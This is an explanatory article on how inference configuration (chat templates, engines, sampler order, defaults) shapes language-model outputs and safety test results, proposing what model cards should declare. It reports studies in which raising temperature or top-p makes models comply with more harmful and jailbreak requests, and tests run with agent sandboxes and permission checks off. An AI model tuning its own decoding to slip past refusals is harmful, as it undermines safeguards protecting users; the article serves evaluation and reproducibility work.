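# Declaring the full inference configuration in model documentation and safety claims

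## What runs when a language model answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and stores the result in files. A fixed set of weights is a checkpoint, which can be identified by a hash (a short fingerprint of the files) or a repository commit. To get output from the weights, someone has to load them into software, put the user's message into the format of the model's training data, perhaps place instructions in front of it, and pick a rule for turning numerical scores into words. These choices make up the inference configuration (inference means running a trained model), which covers everything besides the checkpoint and the user's input that determines the distribution of outputs.

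Developers also publish safety results, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Each result comes from running the checkpoint in a particular configuration, and customers or outside researchers may well run it in a different one. Whether model documentation and safety claims should name the full configuration depends on how much the configuration affects the reply. The easiest way to see that is to follow one request from start to finish.

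### The message becomes a text

The company Hugging Face hosts openly published models and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running them. In an example from *Chat templates*, the company's guide for programmers, an application developer has written a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's messages) that reads, "You are a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate". The user asks, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" At this point the conversation is a list of two records, one with the role "system" that contains the pirate instruction and one with the role "user" that contains the question.

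All models of this type, including those trained for chat, can only continue a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A small program called the chat template therefore turns the list into one text. For Zephyr-7B, the model in the example, that text begins with a marker that opens the system's turn, followed by the pirate instruction and an end marker. The user's turn comes next in the same format and contains the helicopter question. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. In the guide's run, it explained in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food.

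Without that last marker, Hugging Face's guide warns, a model may continue writing the user's message instead of answering. The markers also differ between models, even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which are built on the same base model. The guide says that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse, but gives no figure. In models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, the rendered text can also determine whether the reasoning block is still open when generation starts.

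The model developer normally ships the template with the checkpoint, but whoever runs the server can replace it. Modular, for example, documents a server option that overrides the shipped template with a custom one. Even an unchanged template can produce different text on different days, because it can read the system clock. The library in Docs.rs' *hf chat template* includes a clock set to a fixed time so that tests produce the same text every day.

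A tokenizer then splits the rendered text into tokens and gives each its number in the vocabulary. Some templates write a start-of-text marker and some tokenizers add one, and if both do, the model receives it twice. Hugging Face notes that the duplicate can hurt performance.

### The text becomes scores

The inference engine is the software that loads the weights and computes the output. vLLM and llama.cpp are two common engines, and the Transformers library can also serve as one. For each position in the reply, the engine runs the whole token sequence through the weights and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

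Two engines with the same weights may compute different logits because computers store numbers in a limited number of bits and round them. The Zephyr example loads the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The llama.cpp server runs both 16-bit models and quantized ones, whose weights have been rounded more coarsely to save memory, on graphics cards or ordinary processors. According to Debian's manual page, whoever starts the server can also set the batch size and choose whether to use Flash Attention, a faster way to carry out one of the model's main calculations. Either option can change the order of additions, which can shift the logits slightly, but only because of rounding.

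Quantization can change either the checkpoint or the configuration. A quantized file on disk has its own hash, so it counts here as a different checkpoint. If the operator picks the precision when loading an unchanged file, that choice is part of the configuration.

### The scores become words

The sampler picks the next token. It first turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

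$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}.$$

A temperature below 1 increases the differences between token probabilities, and a temperature above 1 reduces them. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always chooses that token.

Sampling from the full distribution has a known weakness. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote incoherent text that way. They put the blame on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together too likely to come up. Two common settings cut the tail off. Both keep a set $S$ of tokens, drop the rest and rescale:

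$$p'_i = \begin{cases} p_i \,/ \sum_{j \in S} p_j & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under top-k sampling, $S$ holds the $k$ most probable tokens. Under top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, $S$ is the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $\tau$:

$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i \ge \tau.$$

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the top-p threshold is 0.5, so only A and B are kept. After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Top-p is useful because it keeps fewer tokens when one continuation is obvious and more when many are plausible, whereas a fixed $k$ is too large in the first case or too small in the second.

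The repetition penalty deals with the opposite failure, text that loops. It comes from *CTRL* (2019), a paper on a language model of that name, and it divides the logit of any token that has already appeared in the reply so far, $g$, by a constant $\theta$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big(u_i/(T\, I_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(u_j/(T\, I_j)\big)}, \qquad I_i = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } i \in g \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

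*CTRL* recommends greedy decoding with a repetition penalty $\theta$ of about 1.2. Dividing a negative logit by the penalty makes the repeated token more likely, since −2 divided by 1.2 is about −1.67. Code in the library MindNLP therefore multiplies negative scores by the penalty and divides positive ones. Engines also differ on which tokens count as repeats. *CTRL* counts only generated tokens, while vLLM also counts the prompt, so a word in the system prompt is already penalized when the reply begins. A document that gives "repetition penalty 1.2" without naming the engine doesn't specify the formula or which tokens it penalizes.

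*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) describes an "industry-standard" sampler that combines temperature, top-k, top-p and a frequency or repetition penalty. A frequency penalty grows with the number of times a token has occurred. Engines apply these steps in different orders. *Sampling parameters*, the documentation of one engine, puts temperature first and the penalties last. *Sampling args in llama-server*, a personal blog post on the llama.cpp server, gives a default order with the penalties first and temperature last.

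The order in which a sampler applies temperature and top-p can change its output, even when the declared settings are the same. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1, and the settings are a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p threshold of 0.6. If temperature is applied first, the leading token's probability rises to about 0.66. That exceeds the threshold, so top-p removes the other two tokens and the sampler always picks the leading one. If top-p is applied first, the leading two tokens remain, and after temperature is applied the second still has about a 26% chance of being picked.

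Greedy decoding removes only some of these settings. In vLLM, a temperature of zero switches off top-k and top-p but leaves the penalties in force. Greedy decoding also suits some models poorly. Ginart and colleagues report that open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen's QwQ needed a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid falling into loops, although recent chat models mostly avoid them without a penalty, even with greedy decoding. Testing one of these reasoning models with greedy decoding therefore measures behaviour that a sensible deployment would avoid.

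After each choice, the engine appends the new token to the sequence and computes the next set of logits. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes the basic loop, which repeats until the model produces an end token. Real engines have other stopping rules. In vLLM, a caller can specify strings that end the reply, tell the engine to ignore the end token, or cap the number of tokens. The cap in vLLM's sampling class is 16 tokens by default, while Debian's manual page for llama.cpp lists the default as unlimited. A low cap can cut a reply off before it reaches content a safety test would have flagged.

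### Safeguards, and a notation for the whole

On hosted services, the hosting provider or the application developer often surrounds the model with safeguards, meaning filters, classifiers and monitors. A filter on the input can block a request before it reaches the engine. A classifier on the output can stop a reply halfway or replace it with a notice, and a monitor may only record the exchange for someone to act on later. A person who downloads a checkpoint and runs it at home has none of these safeguards unless they add their own.

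Let $x$ stand for the user's input, $y$ for the reply, $w$ for the checkpoint and $c$ for the inference configuration. The output distribution

$$P(y \mid x; w, c)$$

is the probability that the request $x$ brings the reply $y$. Leaving safeguards aside for a moment, it is a product with one factor for each of the reply's $n$ tokens:

$$P(y \mid x; w, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q_c\big(y_t \mid r_c(x), y_{<t}; w\big).$$

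Here $r_c(x)$ is the token sequence that the system prompt, template and tokenizer produce from the user's input, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, and $q_c$ is the distribution that the engine and sampler produce for the next token. The configuration therefore affects both the text the model receives and the choice of each token. Safeguards then move the probability of any reply they block onto whatever the user sees instead.

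Because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, small differences can add up. If a change of engine lowered the probability of every token in a particular 500-token reply by 1%, that exact reply would become about 150 times less likely. This does not show that the model would behave worse, or even differently in a way that matters to a reader, since another reply with the same meaning may take its place. Measurement is needed to tell whether safety results change.

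Different people own different parts of $c$, as the table shows. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may have several of these roles.

| Part of $c$ | What it covers | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions before the user's messages | Application developer; the hosting provider may add its own |
| Chat template and tokenizer settings | Markers, order of the text, inserted dates, start tokens | Model developer; whoever runs the engine can override them |
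| Inference engine and version | Method of calculation, batching, order of the sampler's steps | Engine authors write it; the hosting provider chooses the version and options |
| Numerical precision | Number formats for the loaded weights and for calculation | Hosting provider |
| Sampler settings | Temperature, top-k, top-p, penalties, forbidden or favoured tokens | Model developer suggests values, often in a generation_config file; provider, application developer or user can change them |
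| Reasoning effort | How much intermediate reasoning the model may produce before its answer | Application developer or user, where the provider offers the choice |
| Token limit and stop rules | Maximum length of the reply and of the context, stop strings | Hosting provider or application developer |
| State of the safeguards | Which filters, classifiers and monitors are on, and how strict they are | Hosting provider or application developer |

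The table omits the random seed because the seed selects one draw from $P$ without changing the distribution, though anyone who wants to reproduce a particular reply will need it. Users of a hosted model cannot always access the settings in the table. Google Cloud notes that the parameters available to the caller may differ between models.

### The documents that carry safety results

A model card is a developer's document on a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page record of a model's intended uses and its measured performance under various conditions. A system card covers a model together with its safeguards and deployment. In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. All three may contain safety claims, which are statements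 that a model or system behaves acceptably under stated conditions.

The 2018 proposal already had a place for something like $c$. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to report how performance varies with "instrumentation" and "environment", and gave examples from cameras, where a face detector may do worse with a different lens, in dim light or in humid air. The inference configuration seems to be a fair equivalent for a language model. But their example card for a text model, a classifier of toxic comments, lists only identity terms as factors, and the inference configuration has not become a standard entry since. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has a field for software in an optional section on technical specifications, but none for the chat template, the system prompt or the sampler settings.

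In the notation above, the gap is easy to state. A safety test sends $N$ requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to the model by means of a harness, the software that builds the prompts, calls the model and scores the replies. If the result is a rate of unsafe replies, the test is estimating

$$R(w, c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr\big[\,y \text{ is unsafe}\,\big], \qquad y \sim P(\cdot \mid x_i; w, c).$$

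The rate depends on both $w$ and $c$. A model card that reports it under a model's name specifies at most $w$, and a figure for $w$ alone has no definite meaning until someone fixes $c$ or states the range of configurations over which the figure should hold. So readers of any published safety result need to know which $c$ it describes.

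## Declared settings, defaults and the settings actually used

A document's declared configuration is the set of settings it lists for a safety result. The effective configuration is the set that applied to each request after all defaults and overrides. The rate of unsafe replies $R(w, c)$ depends on the effective configuration, $c$. The two can differ even when every declared value is true. In March 2025, for example, the default settings of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba that accepts images, included a top-p of 0.001 and a top-k of 1. Suppose someone served it with vLLM, set only the temperature, to 1.0, and reported "temperature 1.0". The report would be accurate, but the model would have decoded greedily at any temperature, because a top-k of 1 keeps only the most likely token.

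A declaration $D$ therefore picks out a set of configurations, $\mathcal{C}(D)$, which contains every configuration that fits the declared values. For a given safety figure, the looseness of the declaration is the spread of results across that set:

$$\Delta(D) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}(D)} R(w, c) \;-\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}(D)} R(w, c).$$

Nobody can run every member of $\mathcal{C}(D)$. But two members with very different results are enough to show that a declaration is too loose.

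### What a generation_config file contains

Many model repositories include a file, generation_config.json, that stores the developer's default generation settings. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, lists the defaults that its vLLM server applied when a request omitted the sampler settings. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, these were a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. Qwen3.5-27B had a temperature of 0.6 and the same top-p and top-k. vLLM normally reads these values from generation_config.json, so they are presumably the developer's own. The table lists the usual fields.

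| Field | Effect | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| `do_sample` | In Transformers, "true" means random sampling and "false" means greedy decoding | With "false", temperature, top-p and top-k do nothing. vLLM requests have no such switch and use temperature 0 instead |
| `temperature` | $T$ in the softmax formula | 1.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.6 for Qwen3.5-27B |
| `top_p` | The threshold $\tau$ | 0.95 for both models |
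| `top_k` | The number of tokens kept | 20 for both models |
| `repetition_penalty` | The constant $\theta$ | A value of 1 switches it off |
| `eos_token_id` | The tokens that end a reply | A chat model may have one token for the end of a turn and another for the end of a document. Without the first, it may run on and write the user's next message |
| `max_new_tokens` | A cap on the length of the reply | Optional. vLLM applies it to every request |
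| `transformers_version` | The version of the library that wrote the file | It gives no information on the software that later runs the model |

The generation_config file has no field for the inference engine, the system prompt or the safeguards. The chat template is usually elsewhere in the repository, either in the tokenizer's configuration or in its own file. So if a report states only that a test "used the model's generation_config", readers can't tell what full text the model received. The file's values are also only recommendations, and the developer's own safety evaluators may have used others.

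Developers can edit a model's generation_config.json after release without changing the weights, and users sometimes ask them to. In *Update generation_config.json*, the user chriswritescode proposed a change to a released model's file to stop replies from looping under the inference engine SGLang, and later closed the request. If a developer accepts such a change, people who download identical weights a week apart can get different defaults.

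### Which value wins

A sampler setting can come from the request, from the options with which someone started the server, from the repository's file or from the engine's built-in defaults. Let $a_f$, $s_f$, $g_f$ and $e_f$ be the values of setting $f$ in these four places. The usual rule is

$$c_f = \text{the first of } (a_f,\ s_f,\ g_f,\ e_f) \text{ that has a value.}$$

The rule applies to each setting separately, so the request to Qwen2.5-VL could use the temperature set by the caller and the top-k from the file.

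According to vLLM's documentation as of July 2026, the server option `--generation-config` defaults to "auto", which loads the generation configuration file from the model's folder or repository. Setting the option to "vllm" makes the server ignore that file, and setting it to a folder path makes the server load a different one. A second option, `--override-generation-config`, sets individual values. The server merges these with the file under "auto" and uses only the overrides under "vllm". For example, if an operator serves Qwen3.5-27B and overrides the temperature with 0.5, the server also applies the file's top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20 under "auto", but applies no top-p or top-k cut under "vllm".

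vLLM's *openai compatible server*, the guide for people who send requests to it, carries a warning that the server applies the repository's file by default. OpenAI's client library, which many programs use to reach such servers, has no argument of its own for top-k, so callers have to pass it as an extra parameter. Anyone who overlooks this leaves top-k to the file or the engine.

Length limits work differently, because vLLM treats any `max_new_tokens` value in the file as a ceiling for the whole server. A request can lower this limit but not raise it, so a tester who declares the limit in the request may be declaring the wrong number.

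The settings used also depend on how a program calls vLLM. A program that uses vLLM as a library, without a server, gets the file's values only if it passes no sampling settings. If it passes only a temperature, vLLM uses its own defaults for the other settings. The same temperature can therefore be used with a different top-p in the library than on the server.

In early 2025, an update switched the server's defaults from vLLM's own values to those in the repository's file. After upgrading, an operator could get different sampling settings with the same start command and the same requests.

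Transformers has a similar order. Arguments in the call override the repository's generation_config.json, and that file overrides the library's defaults, which select greedy decoding. llama.cpp doesn't read generation_config.json because it loads models from converted files in its own format. Values in the request override the server's start options, which override built-in defaults that include a temperature of 0.8. The developer's recommendations apply only if someone copied them into the converted file or the start command. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, lets whoever packages a model set parameters in a file called a Modelfile. That person may have no connection with the developer or the tester. Options in the request override the Modelfile's parameters, which override Ollama's defaults.

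For example, a user might send Qwen3.5-4B the same request through two engines without setting a temperature. Feng and colleagues report that vLLM used its own defaults for this model, which suggests that the model's repository supplied no sampler values.

| Source of the value | vLLM | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Server options | Nothing | No server |
| Repository's file | No sampler values | No sampler values |
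| Engine's defaults | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | Greedy decoding |
| Effective behaviour | Random draw from the full distribution | Most likely token every time |
| Chance of the leading token, if its probability is 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

With Qwen3.5-27B, vLLM and Transformers would both read the temperature of 0.6 from the file. If the operator started vLLM with the option that ignores the file, vLLM would use a temperature of 1 and the two engines would differ again. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the most likely token would then have a 50% chance of being sampled in vLLM and about 61% in Transformers.

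### Papers and scripts that disagree

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examines how often published settings are enough to rerun a test. It compares the documentation of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with their released code on nine points, including chat formatting, decoding, token limits and stop strings. The documentation matched the code in 28 of the 72 comparisons, left the point undefined in 36 and contradicted the code in 8. None of the benchmarks documented its stop strings. These benchmarks measure knowledge and skill, not safety, but safety tests depend on the same settings.

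One contradiction is in CyberMetric, a set of multiple-choice questions whose paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, but whose released script sends none of these. Berriche and colleagues ran 500 questions with the paper's settings and again with greedy decoding. Primus-Merged, a small model specialized in cybersecurity, scored 57.2% with sampling and 17.2% with greedy decoding. Its answers were graded differently in the two runs on 274 questions. Given the two scores, sampling must have turned 237 wrong answers into right ones and 37 right answers into wrong ones.

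The 40-point gap comes mostly from answer formatting, not knowledge of cybersecurity. CyberMetric's prompt asks for the format "ANSWER: X", where X is a letter. With greedy decoding, Primus-Merged tended to continue these instructions instead of answering, so the script found no letter to score. With sampling, it produced the required format more often. Eight of the ten models moved by 3 points or less, and Primus-Nemotron, a larger relative of Primus-Merged, gained 11.4. The 40-point gap is therefore an extreme case, but a reader could not have predicted from CyberMetric's declared settings which model would be affected. The audit does not estimate how much the scores would vary if the sampled runs were repeated.

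The released script sends no temperature, so it decodes greedily only if the software behind it does so by default. With Qwen3.5-4B on vLLM, it would sample at a temperature of 1.0. Berriche and colleagues describe the script as effectively greedy, which seems too strong, because an auditor can't determine the settings actually used from the code alone.

A larger gap came from RedSage-Bench, whose script ends each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the first line break falls inside that reasoning, so every reply came back empty and the model scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues removed that stop string, raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048 and deleted the reasoning before scoring. The score rose to 85.9%, a gain that reflects all three changes together.

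In SecEval, a five-token limit had a similar result. The team ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any limit below 16 tokens, so all 2,189 requests failed. The script saved the error messages as replies, found stray letters from A to D in them and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the accuracy was 81.4%.

Faults of this kind produce implausibly low scores on a knowledge test, which give evaluators a reason to suspect a problem. The same faults may go unnoticed on a safety test, because a scorer that looks for harmful content would probably count an empty reply or an error message as safe.

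The description of the local test machines in Berriche and colleagues' own paper also has a gap, giving version numbers for Python and Nvidia's CUDA software but none for vLLM or Transformers. Readers have to turn to the released repository for the exact run configurations.

### Settings recovered from recorded requests

Feng and colleagues tested 11 models with five coding-agent programs, which manage the model's tools and build its requests, in 51 combinations. To find out what each program had sent, they recorded every exchange through a proxy between the program and the model. They then checked the inference settings against the last recorded request of each run.

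The check showed that only one of the five programs, Mini-SWE-agent, passed the planned settings to the models. The other four, Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, sent no temperature. With those four, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B ran at the server's default of 1.0 instead of the planned 0.6. Qwen3.5-27B ran at 0.6 with all five programs because its default matched the plan. Four models on Alibaba's hosting service ran at the service's default temperature instead of the planned 0. A paper that declared only the planned settings would have been wrong for most of its runs.

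Codex requested medium reasoning effort for GPT-5.5 but low effort for the newer GPT-5.6-Sol, so comparing their safety results under Codex also compares two effort levels. OpenCode requested medium effort for both. Pi didn't request an effort level, but reasoning may still have been on because some services enable it by default. The output cap was 8,192 tokens per call in OpenCode and Pi, but 128,000 for Claude models in Mini-SWE-agent.

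For the Qwen models that the team hosted itself, Claude Code requested high reasoning effort, but the proxy translated this into the engine's "extra-high" level. A log taken before the translation would therefore show a different level from the one the engine received. Testers can get a log closer to the effective configuration by recording the request closer to the engine.

A request doesn't show all the settings actually used, because it contains no value for any setting the program left out. Feng and colleagues could fill in the missing values for their own vLLM servers because they knew the defaults, but customers of hosted models often can't.

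A vLLM server can attach a fingerprint to its replies. By default, the fingerprint contains vLLM's version, the way the server splits the model across processors, and an eight-character hash of the configuration. A changed fingerprint is a useful sign that the setup has changed, but the settings can't be recovered from the hash. The operator can also replace the fingerprint with any text or leave it out. The fingerprint may also miss some changes. vLLM's code describes one configuration hash that excludes everything before the token IDs enter the model and everything after the model's last internal layer. If the fingerprint follows the same rule, changing the chat template or temperature doesn't change it.

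The other source is a server endpoint, `/server_info`, that returns the engine's settings and environment details. Xunzhuo (2026), in *[Rust Frontend] Add /server_info to Rust frontend*, extended it to a newer version of vLLM's web server in June 2026. A caller can change the sampler with each request, so a tester needs both this output and the request log.

### Four common declarations

"Default settings" is the least specific of the phrases in common use. It could describe either column of the Qwen3.5-4B table, although one uses random sampling and the other uses greedy decoding. It could also describe the settings of any agent program that chooses its own reasoning effort and token limit. The word "default" alone doesn't determine any sampler values, but readers could work out most of them if they also had the engine's name, version and start options, and the repository's commit.

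Declaring "temperature 0" helps a lot, since it normally means greedy decoding, but it doesn't specify the penalties, stop strings, token limits or any of the prompt. For example, RedSage-Bench's generative script used a temperature of 0, and Qwen3.6's scores of 0.0% and 85.9% are both consistent with that declaration.

"ChatML" is a convention, originally from OpenAI, for marking where each message begins and ends. Many developers have adopted it with variations. From the name, a reader can infer roughly what the markers look like, but not whether the template inserts a system prompt when the caller supplies none, how it presents tools, whether it adds the date, or whether it opens a reasoning block before the reply. Even the exact template file can leave some of this open, so only the rendered text shows the model's exact input. In vLLM, for example, one server option passes default arguments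 to the template, and another, off by default, lets callers supply their own template with each request.

If an operator names no revision, vLLM loads the repository's default version. That version changes whenever the developer updates it, so "latest version" can refer to different files on different days. The tokenizer and any custom model code have separate revision options. A commit id usually fixes the weights, the generation_config file and the template together, as long as the engine takes all of them from that repository. Berriche and colleagues downloaded the revisions that were current at the time but recorded the commit ids, so others can recover the same weights. A declaration also needs the engine's exact version, because defaults can change between versions, as vLLM's did in 2025.

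### A minimum declaration

The cases above suggest that a document should contain six entries for each safety result. Each entry removes a difference that changed a score or a setting in those cases, or that would change the meaning of the result.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Repository, commit id and hashes of the weight files. For a hosted model, the provider's exact model identifier |
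| Software | Name and exact version of the inference engine, its start options and the number format; name and version of the harness and of any agent program |
| Prompt | The full rendered text of at least one request, including the system prompt and all markers, with hashes of the template and tokenizer files |
| Sampler | The resolved value of every sampler setting, stop string and token limit, and the reasoning effort, each with its source |
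| Date | Day and time of the run, with the time zone |
| Safeguards | Which filters, classifiers and monitors were on, and how strict they were. For agents, also the permission settings |

The word "resolved" in the sampler entry excludes values such as "auto", which should also be excluded from the engine's start options. In vLLM, an automatic number format means float16 for a checkpoint stored in 32 bits and bfloat16 for one stored in bfloat16. An automatic context length depends on the graphics card's memory, so the same command can produce different limits on two machines. For the Qwen3.5-27B server described earlier, a resolved entry would start with "temperature 0.5 (server option), top-p 0.95 (repository file), top-k 20 (repository file)", followed by the penalties and limits.

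The safeguards entry is useful even for a test of the model alone, because without it readers can't tell whether the test included safeguards. Berriche and colleagues report that they disabled the provider's content filters for both of their hosted models. Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code without its permission checks and Codex without its approval checks or built-in sandbox, and they warn against reading their harm rates as results for the stricter modes.

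Compiling all this by hand for every result would be tedious and error-prone, but software can do most of it. The harness that Berriche and colleagues released stores the decoding settings, token limit, stop rules, prompt configuration, model name, engine and time of each run. The sample record in their paper omits a template hash and the state of the safeguards, but both would be easy to add.

Developers may object to the prompt entry because they regard their system prompts as confidential. They could publish a hash of the rendered text and show the text to an auditor, who could confirm that the hash matches. Outside readers could still tell whether the prompt had changed between two results, though they couldn't repeat the test.

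Testers of hosted models will have to leave some entries incomplete, since they may not see the engine or the provider's defaults. If their program never sent a temperature, the accurate entry is "not sent, provider's default unknown". Readers could not distinguish a guessed value of 1.0 from one that someone had checked.

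## How sampler settings and inference engines change safety results

Suppose a model has just read a harmful request and only two tokens can start its reply. One begins a refusal and has a logit of 2, and the other begins a compliant answer and has a logit of 0. Greedy decoding always picks the refusal. If the engine samples at temperature $T$, the softmax formula gives the compliance token a probability of

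$$p_{\text{comply}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2/T}}.$$

| Sampler settings | Chance of the compliance token |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Temperature 1 | 11.9% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 20.9% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.85 | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 11.9% |
| Temperature 1.5 applied first, then top-p 0.85 | 20.9% |
| Top-p 0.85 applied first, then temperature 1.5 | 0% |

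At temperature 1, the refusal token has a probability of 88.1%, so a top-p of 0.85 removes the compliance token, while a top-p of 0.9 keeps it. The last two rows declare the same values, but their engines apply the steps in a different order. A report that gives "temperature 1.5, top-p 0.85" without naming the engine could therefore mean either no failures or a failure in about one reply out of five.

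Raising the temperature can increase or decrease the rate of unsafe replies, $R(w, c)$, depending on how strongly the model favors refusing or answering each request. A higher temperature makes the less likely token more likely, so the model sometimes refuses a request it would normally answer and sometimes answers one it would normally refuse. For example, suppose that under greedy decoding a model refuses 94 of 100 harmful requests, with a margin of 8 between the logits for refusing and answering, and answers the other 6 with a margin of 0.5. Greedy decoding gives 6 unsafe replies, while sampling at temperature 1 gives about 3.8 on average. If the margin on the 94 refusals were only 2, sampling would give about 15.

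In real replies, whether the model helps also depends on more than one token. A model can begin with a refusal and then help anyway, or begin to help and then stop. The two-token example shows why results can change, but measuring the size of the change requires tests on real models.

### Measured effects of temperature, top-p and top-k

The best-known early result comes from Huang and colleagues (released 2023, published 2024). *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that decoding settings alone can move the safety rates of open models from near zero to over 95% on the same prompts. Those figures are the ends of a range, so they don't show what an ordinary change of settings would do. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

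In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method called PreSafe to train reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before writing out their reasoning. They applied it to two small open models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, one based on Qwen with 7 billion weights and one based on Llama with 8 billion. They then varied the temperature, top-p and top-k, and measured the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse. The requests came from StrongReject, a set of 313 requests that break usage policies, and WildJailbreak, a harder set of adversarial requests.

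Failures generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, and on WildJailbreak both models' failures rose steeply above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, although very high values still made the models less safe. Chen and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers, so the size of the rise is uncertain. They varied the settings only for models with PreSafe training, so the original models may respond differently.

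The same paper's main results use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. With those settings, the Qwen-based model failed on 5.4% of StrongReject requests and 18.8% of WildJailbreak requests. Someone who serves it at a temperature of 1 should expect it to fail on more than 18.8% of WildJailbreak requests, because the failure rate rises steeply with temperature in that range.

Switching off the reasoning made a larger difference. With reasoning, the original Qwen-based model failed to refuse 70.9% of StrongReject requests and 79.6% of WildJailbreak requests. Without it, the failure rates were 3.1% and 24.8%, but the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, also fell from 50.0% to 19.3%. Shortening the reasoning with a token limit reduced failures on StrongReject fairly steadily, but had little effect on WildJailbreak until almost no reasoning was left. If a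 declaration lists the temperature and top-p but omits the reasoning mode, readers can't know which of these failure rates to expect.

The figures from the two parts of the paper are hard to compare because different language models judged the replies. The original Llama-based model failed on 52.9% of StrongReject requests when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge, but on 32.3% in the supplementary tests, where GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The change of judge may not explain the whole gap, but a difference between two published safety rates may come from the harness rather than the model's configuration.

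### Refusals that flip between runs

A tester who runs each request once sees only the reply that the random seed selects. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a different seed or temperature changes the result. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures with five seeds each, for 20 replies per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A request counts as flipping if its replies don't all have the same label.

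| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Across all 20 replies | Share of replies that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

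Google's Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models, though none was fully stable. All four are small, and larger or closed models may behave differently. Gemma also refused least often, so stability doesn't imply safety. Qwen 3 8B refused most often, but that figure needs some caution because Larsen limited replies to 512 tokens and the model can write long reasoning before it answers. If reasoning was on, some replies may have been cut off before the model gave any help. The study's list of settings doesn't include the reasoning mode.

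Many of the flips were only between refusal and partial help, which makes the headline figures less alarming. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Copyright requests also account for much of the instability. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 on self-harm. Replies seem to vary most when it is unclear whether the request is harmful.

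Higher temperatures made individual decisions less consistent in this study, but they did not raise the average rate of harm. The compliance rate was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen suggests that high temperatures may have produced less coherent replies that didn't help anyone. The models may also have refused firmly and complied hesitantly, which makes the rate fall as temperature rises, as in the example of 100 requests. This need not conflict with the PreSafe curves, because Larsen used plain requests, which models tend to refuse firmly, while refusals of WildJailbreak's disguised requests probably have a smaller margin.

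Larsen also asked how many runs per request an evaluator needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, one greedy run matched the majority label of five runs for 98.7% of requests. At a temperature of 1.0, one run matched it for 90.3% of requests and three runs for 94.8%. Larsen therefore recommends one run per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

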